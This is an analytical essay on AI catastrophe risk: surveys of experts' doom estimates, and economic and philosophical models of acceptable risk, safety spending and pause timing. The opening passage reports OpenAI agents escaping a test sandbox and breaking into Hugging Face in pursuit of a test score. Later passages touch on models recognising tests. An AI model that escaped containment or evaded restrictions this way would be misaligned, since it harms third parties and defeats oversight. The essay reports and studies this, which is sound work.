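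One of the investigators is just as worried. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Others see a more ordinary failure. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes the incident as an agent pursuing a test objective far beyond what the researchers had intended. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* blames poor oversight and disclosure. It argues that engineers watching the test should have been able to stop it, and that the incident would not have triggered a report under any frontier AI law in California, Illinois or New York. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere",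 a conclusion that would alarm many cautious people.

These readings of what happened in July can both be true, since the agents were misaligned and OpenAI failed to watch them. But they lead to different expectations about the future. If better monitoring would have stopped the attack, companies can fix the problem without slowing down, but if the damage stayed small because the agents were not capable of more, it will grow as models improve. METR later reviewed Anthropic's risk report and judged catastrophic risk to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which fits the more worrying reading.

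The incident is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It supports their claim that a system may seek access and evade restrictions to achieve some other goal. But the agents were pursuing a test score, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for, and nothing they did came close to overpowering humanity.

### Published estimates

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then wrote that AI could kill all humans. His estimate was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026).

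Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several other estimates.

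| Person or group | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | "Doom" | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI (August 2026) | "Doom" | 10% to 20% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | About 20% |
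| Dario Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | 10% to 25% |
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | Upward of 90% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist | "Doom" | 99.99% |

These people are not a representative sample. Journalists quote them because they are famous or because their estimates are striking, and several chose to work on AI safety because they already thought AI was dangerous.

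Scribner reports a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if AI development continued on its current path. The highest figures were 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and the lowest was 12.8% for false information. Catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction, so these figures don't measure the same thing as Hubinger's.

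*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A second group was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents evidently had no settled number in mind and the wording influenced their answers.

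Experienced forecasters have given much lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that included 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Their median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' median was 3%. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates were still almost as far apart.

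Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This does not show how likely they thought the dangers were, because a person could support a slowdown over a 2% risk of extinction or over a high risk of something milder.

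The American public is worried too. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. People can reasonably worry about something they think unlikely, but SmarterArticles describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Most Americans still want development slowed rather than stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

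### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people are estimating different things. Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate was 3% for AI causing human extinction and 12% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and about 2%.

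Estimates also cover different periods, which readers easily lose track of. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly and then restates it as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. A 10% risk over ten years also implies a much higher annual risk than 10% by 2100. If the annual risk stayed constant, Hubinger's minimum of 10% would amount to about 54% by the end of the century. It probably would not, since the risk might be concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes people.

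Many estimates depend on what people do about the danger. MIRI's figure assumes that governments don't respond aggressively, and the 272 experts assumed that development would continue on its current path. Amodei says the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully". For example, someone might put the risk at 90% without strong policies and 10% with them. If they also saw a 50% chance that strong policies would be adopted, their overall estimate would be 50%, and a news report could quote any of the three figures.

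Real disagreement remains after these corrections. Much of it comes from how likely people think each step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is, because the probabilities multiply. A person who is 95% sure that a superintelligence would have dangerous goals, and 95% sure that it would then prevail, puts the chance of both at about 90%. The chance falls to 9% for someone who gives each step 30%. Both figures assume that somebody builds a superintelligence.

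People also disagree about which past events are relevant. Forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares start from cases where a much more capable group competed with a less capable one, which often went badly for the weaker side. Neither comparison fits well, because people have never built a technology more intelligent than themselves.

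Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people who find the question too complicated make up a number. Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Hinton has given an estimate himself but largely agrees, telling CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Nobody has measured this risk. But a government that decides how fast companies may develop AI has to act on some view of the danger, and a rough number at least lets other people see that view and challenge it. The difference between estimates of 10% and 20% means little. The gap between 0.38% and 90% is more informative because it reflects different beliefs about how AI works and how quickly it will improve.

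Forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, which gives some reason to doubt the lowest risk estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. An estimate of extinction risk that assumed much slower progress is now out of date, though forecasters who underestimated that progress could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

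## How much risk the benefits could justify

A philosopher and three economists have calculated the highest risk of extinction that the benefits of advanced AI could justify, and their answers range from 97% to about one in 100,000. The answers differ mostly because the four make different assumptions about how much a longer or richer life is worth, and few of those assumptions concern AI itself.

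### A choice between now and never

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having heart surgery than playing Russian roulette, the comparison opponents sometimes make. People can safely decline to play Russian roulette, but a patient who declines surgery has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation could kill the patient at once or bring many more years in better health. The right choice depends on how dangerous the operation is and on how long and how well the patient would live with and without it.

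His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Life expectancy under a constant annual risk is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years in this case.

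Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The general version uses *hazard rates*, meaning the probability per year of dying given survival so far:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the hazard rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ represent quality of life before and after. In the example, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and the two weights are equal. If AI added only 20 years of life, by curing some diseases but doing nothing about ageing, m₁ would be 1/60 and the threshold would fall to 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

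The threshold hardly depends on the figure of 1,400 years. A life expectancy of 400 years would still give 90%. Even serious doubt about rejuvenation lowers the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose there were only a 1% chance that a safe superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, and that otherwise they would live their usual 40. Life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the threshold would be a 25% chance of killing everyone.

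This happens because the formula treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Few people value their lives that way. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His later models allow for this reluctance and for *discounting*, or counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Adding his middle discount rate of 3% a year to both hazard rates in the yes-or-no formula is enough alone to lower the threshold from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much.

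Bostrom disputes the stronger claim that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. He argues that old age seems unattractive because it now brings illness and decline, which rejuvenation would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. Old people evidently want to go on living, but the patients' answers can't show how much anyone would value living past 700.

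The 40-year estimate deserves as much scrutiny as the 1,400-year one, because it assumes that nobody alive today will get rejuvenation medicine without superintelligence. If ordinary research and weaker AI had an even chance of producing the same treatments in time, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the threshold would drop to 49%.

### When to stop: a model of growth and risk

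Economists have mostly asked about wealth instead. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. In his simple model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The survivors then consume the higher amount forever.

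Society should keep going as long as one more year does more good than harm. Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero, and let u′(c) be the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Another year of AI adds g × c to consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c). It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). The size of the population and the discount rate multiply both amounts equally, so they cancel out. The gain and the loss are equal when

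u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop once this value reaches g/δ, and should never start if it is already higher.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times average annual consumption. The life of a 40-year-old is usually valued at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and average consumption is around $40,000 a year. He then supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, with a 1% risk of extinction each year. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

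How much risk the benefits could justify depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, wellbeing is logarithmic in consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With logarithmic wellbeing, and c measured as a multiple of today's consumption, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, when people are about 55 times as rich as today. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today, which takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, society should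 stop after 2.4 years, when the chance of extinction is 2%.

If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5. That is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Nobody can measure an annual extinction risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so no government could use the rule to set a stopping date. The rule is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

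### Why the value of extra wealth matters so much

When γ is 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. On the scale in Jones's example, the average American now gets 6 units of wellbeing a year and could never get more than 7, even with unlimited wealth. Risking all 6 units to gain one more makes sense only if the risk is below one in seven, or about 14%. If wellbeing instead grows logarithmically with consumption, it has no upper limit, so enough wealth can make up for any risk short of certain death.

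A second model tests this with the most generous assumption possible, that AI makes consumption infinite on the day it launches. The only risk is a one-time chance of extinction at launch. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of at most 7.1%. This is half of the one in seven, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring them much of the same gain without AI. With γ at 1 or below, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

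Most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, which favours the cautious answers. But these estimates come from ordinary decisions about work, saving and insurance, and nobody knows whether they also apply to how people would or should weigh the survival of humanity.

### Why longer lives change the result

The acceptable risk changes if AI also improves medicine. Jones remarks in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) that people who already live well don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would gain more from extra years to enjoy what they have. His second model therefore includes a version in which AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk that would be worth taking.

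| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Lower mortality has this effect because a person gains as much by avoiding death from cancer as by avoiding death in an AI catastrophe, and that gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. Longer life accounts for nearly all of the 26.5% in the bottom row. Bostrom's formula, with Jones's death rates and a 1% discount rate, gives 25% for longer life alone.

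So Bostrom and Jones disagree less than you might think from their headline figures of 97% and 4%. For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, the case for taking a large risk depends on medicine, and wealth adds little. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. If that were the chance of extinction, then at a γ of 2 it would be far too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but acceptable if lifespans also doubled. The benefits therefore justify much less risk for readers who doubt that AI will overcome the slowness of drug trials than for those who share Amodei's hopes for medicine.

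### A planner who accepts almost no risk

The most cautious figures come from Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to develop AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their main example, AI takes over the important decisions in the economy. Growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year if the AI is aligned, but everyone dies immediately if it is misaligned. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner should go ahead only if the probability of extinction is below 0.28%, which is lower than even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%.

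The threshold is very sensitive to risk aversion. It rises to about 45% with logarithmic wellbeing and falls to about 0.001% if risk aversion is 2. Jones found the same effect of curvature, but it is much stronger here.

It is stronger largely because of a choice of scale. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero when a person has just enough to survive. Their published results fit the formula only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. The number looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would mean a person could survive on one dollar a year. On this scale, people already have more than 99% of the wellbeing that wealth could give them, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from growth. The scale also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. If the planner used Jones's value of life and left everything else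 unchanged, the threshold would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

Discounting also implies that the planner who refuses a 1% chance of extinction today would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, wellbeing that far in the future counts for about a 350th of its value today. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that trade, so the discount rate can't adequately represent their reasons.

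The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence for refusing nearly all risk. Growiec and Prettner are more persuasive about dangers that appear late. An AI might be well aligned at first and then fail to adjust as people learn more about what they need, or its activities might do damage that builds up slowly. A single probability of disaster at launch leaves out both possibilities.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

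People could also pay to lower the risk from AI, whatever level they would accept. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

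How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage fall in extinction risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption. With a deliberately low η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

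The full calculation usually supports more spending. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk within ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP a year and is at least 1% in most cases. It is zero in some cases where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

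Nobody knows how effective the spending would be. Safety research may be short of good ideas and experienced people, and a sudden increase in funding would buy less of either than the model implies. In his slides, Jones suggests a more modest $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety work.

His conclusion should appeal to optimists too, since it doesn't depend on whether building AI is a good idea. If survivors can expect to live for centuries, each percentage point of extinction risk means a greater expected loss, so people who would accept a 25% risk for such long lives have even more reason to pay to reduce it.

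### Future generations

Bostrom's 97% counts only people who exist now. It is easy to see roughly what happens if future people count equally. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for another 100,000 years. For each person alive today, that is 100,000 further years of life for somebody. The condition for launching becomes

(1 − x) × (1,400 + 100,000) > 40 + 100,000

and the threshold falls from 97% to about 1.3%. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it falls to about 0.14%. The longer lives of the present generation are still a benefit, but they are tiny compared with everything that extinction would prevent.

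This calculation treats the lives of future people as equally good and long with or without superintelligence. If AI improved their lives, they would gain from the gamble too. Jones finds that giving the future much more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged. If AI halves mortality, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. Part of that increase comes from the population growing faster when fewer people die, but even in a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a 50% risk.

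However, these high figures depend on comparing AI now with no AI ever, and they assume that without AI people would keep dying at the old rate forever. If people would find the same cures another way a century later, AI would prevent a century of unnecessary deaths, whereas extinction would end human life for all the centuries after that. Future generations would then gain little from a quick launch and could lose a great deal.

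Superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such dangers against the risk from AI and concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. That creates a problem for safety research, since a technique that makes AI somewhat safer could lead selfish developers to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

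Bostrom has defended his narrower view by pointing out that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and often care little about people in other countries. By that standard, counting all eight billion people equally is generous. But governments seldom make decisions that could end humanity, so their usual priorities are a poor guide to this decision.

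### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, which has led to one of the sharpest objections to his model. If only average life expectancy matters, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than definitely killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would think the second option monstrous. But the first seems even worse, because the second would leave about 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. Critics conclude that anyone who rejects the second option should also reject the first.

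Bostrom answers that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, and he built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, even if the expected results are the same. The lottery would also leave some people with centuries of life and others with none, while the gamble treats everyone alike.

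These are good reasons to think the lottery is worse than the equal-outcome calculation suggests. They don't make extinction any less bad, and the objection still applies at lower probabilities. A 30% chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths as killing 2.4 billion people with certainty, but it might also leave nobody alive to continue humanity.

Jones concedes a version of this point. In his models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that taking this feeling seriously could lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for the feeling. A family or species can survive the deaths of some members by having more children, but not a disaster that kills all of them at once.

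### Who gains, and who agrees to the risk

An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. The threshold would then be 33% for someone with 40 years left, 67% for an old person with 10 years left and 25% for a young person with 60. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way, and argues that the old, the sick and the poor have least to lose and most to gain, so a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should take the risk sooner.

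Wealth has a similar effect in Jones's first model. With γ at 2, Americans who consume twice the average value a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption. That is above the stopping point of 10, so they should refuse to run the AI. Someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. They should want the AI to run for about 11 years, at a total extinction risk of about 11%.

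Both arguments assume that the gains reach the people who need them most. Poor people would lose everything if they died in a catastrophe, but those who survived might wait decades for a treatment or never get it. The case for moving fast to help the poor therefore depends on how good the plans for sharing the benefits are.

The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, however good the odds, and a failed operation kills only the patient. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey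 to prove this, but it is consistent with American polls in which most respondents want AI development slowed.

Someone with a fatal illness could reply that nobody asked for their consent to a delay, either, which is a fair objection to the view that waiting wrongs nobody. But this objection supports letting the public decide, and gives no special authority to the companies that want to go ahead.

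At present, a small number of people would make the decision, and they may be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner think the careers and public statements of some political leaders and heads of AI companies suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs aren't very risk-averse, which would put them near the logarithmic case, where a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable. He adds that AI companies don't bear the full consequences of the risks they impose on everyone else, so even a company that calculated carefully would accept more risk than the public should.

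Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and in a foreword to the online version he recommends "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers". Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still spreading them. That is harsh, because Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's subtitle. But he also draws a practical conclusion, which is to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. That advice depends on how fast the risk would fall while people waited.

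## How long it is worth waiting

People may be able to lower the risk from AI before taking it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks good choices could make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

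The odds of a safe launch of advanced AI aren't fixed, but that doesn't establish how far or how fast they can improve. If safety work lowers the risk over time, people have to decide how long to wait, and some of them will die of ordinary causes before the launch.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom extends his comparison of now and never to cover this choice. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the hazard rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch. The probability P that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate k as safety work advances. Life expectancy, if the launch happens after t years, is

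E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times life expectancy afterwards.

The best date is easier to find by asking whether to wait one more year. Waiting lowers the risk by about k × P. It also gives each person a probability m₀ of dying first, which costs them a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − P). The year of waiting is itself a year of life, worth m₁ on the same scale. Waiting therefore pays as long as

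k × P + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − P)

and people should launch once the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Setting the slope of E(t) to zero, as Bostrom does in an appendix, gives the same rule.

This example uses his earlier figures (m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400) and assumes that an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk. If k is 10% a year, people should launch when the risk falls to 19%, which takes about 9.5 years. If k is 50%, they should wait until it falls to 4.6%, which takes about 4.8 years. If k is 1%, the threshold is 69%, so they should launch at once because the risk is already lower.

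Bostrom's tables give the share of the risk that disappears each year. This differs slightly from a constant rate, because a constant rate of 50% removes only 39% of the risk in a year. His results for several starting risks are as follows.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
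| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, which is a misprint.)

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, with k at 1%, a year's wait lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, and the loss from deaths during that year is more than twice as large as that gain. When progress is fast, people should wait for a much lower risk, but they reach it soon. With a starting risk of 50%, no wait is worthwhile if k is below about 2.4%, and the longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, when k is near 8%.

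For any k between 4% and 20%, the best wait in this model is between 7 and 10 years. The risk of extinction at launch varies much more, from 37% if k is 4% to 11% if k is 20%, so launching at the optimal time can still be extremely dangerous.

### Discounting and a better life

Discounting the future by 3% a year usually lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. With a 50% starting risk and 10% of the risk removed each year, the wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. With only 1% removed each year, it grows from zero to 29 years.

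The prospect of a better life after the launch shortens the wait. If life became twice as good, the wait would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it became ten times as good, to 4.1. But even an unlimited improvement would leave a wait of about 3.6 years, because people with more to gain also have more reason to make sure the launch succeeds. When the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait, since impatient people want the better life to begin sooner.

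Bostrom also allows for extra years being worth less to people who already expect many. This adjustment raises the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years in the case where life becomes twice as good. People would then launch at a risk of about 21%.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate and that a superintelligence is ready to launch whenever people choose. Neither assumption is realistic, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

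He expects the pause to be much more productive because, once AGI exists, researchers can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Before then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He calls this gain a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easiest problems first.

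In his examples, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk roughly in half. Researchers working before AGI existed would need more than 12 years to achieve the same reduction at 5% a year. If AGI is five years away and 10% of the risk disappears each year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, and under four months if it starts at 20%.

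This is why Bostrom advises hurrying to AGI and then slowing down, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime, and the starting risk is 50%. If developers could reach AGI immediately, the best choice in his model is to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch five years sooner than if they had reached AGI on schedule and then paused for the same time. But even on his assumptions, the risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, because they would have skipped five years of earlier safety work.

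The windfall is also an assumption. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect it, but he chose the 70% figure for illustration. If the real system turned out to be as hard to understand as its predecessors, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it.

He adds that developers should not fix the length of the pause in advance. In another version of the model, they don't know how dangerous their system is, so they test it repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk. They launch sooner after a series of passes and later after failures. In one scenario this cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another it doubles the wait from 1.5 years to 3. The benefit depends on tests that reflect the system's real risk, which is harder to ensure when models can recognise that they are being tested.

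### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Clumsy rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where there is less outside scrutiny. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies were forbidden to train new models, progress could jump when the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with the intermediate systems.

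A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors might feel the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent an endless pause unless one developer or international body controlled the timing.

The kind of pause therefore matters. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, well short of the 1.3 years needed in several of his examples. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and of a shift to military work. An international ban could cover military work too, but if it were enforced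 everywhere, nobody would be left to continue development and the ban might never end. He sees some promise in a narrower deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these harms is, and most are reasons to design a pause well rather than to avoid one. For example, a fixed end date would make the pause less likely to become permanent, and slowing development instead of halting it would reduce any sudden jump in progress afterward. But his list shows one way the model's answer is too favorable to waiting, because the only harm of waiting it includes is the deaths that occur in the meantime.

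### What one or two extra years would buy

Amodei agrees that extra time is worth more at some stages than at others. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show such behaviour, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He therefore now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

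That is a strong claim about k. Suppose the risk is 25%, the top of Amodei's range. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, two extra years bring it down only to about 20%. Halving the risk in two years would require removing about 29% a year. Removing 50% a year would bring it down to about 6%. Amodei gives plausible reasons to think research is more productive than it was in 2023, but he has no measurement showing that it reduces risk this quickly.

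Bostrom would hurry until AGI exists and then pause, while Amodei wants to slow down before models become that capable. The choice depends partly on whether a finished but undeployed system is safe to study. In Bostrom's model, all the danger from AI comes at launch, so developers can keep the system in the laboratory for a year without risk from it. However, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, the productive part of Bostrom's pause would also be one of the most dangerous periods, and developers would need reliable containment before it began.

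Amodei also worries that AI is increasingly speeding up the development of its successors. This matters because safety work has to improve faster than the systems become more dangerous. If researchers learn how to make this year's model 30% safer while next year's model is twice as dangerous, the risk goes up. A delay may therefore gain nothing if companies keep building more capable systems during it. Slower growth in capabilities would let the same amount of safety research achieve more.

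### Reasons to wait longer

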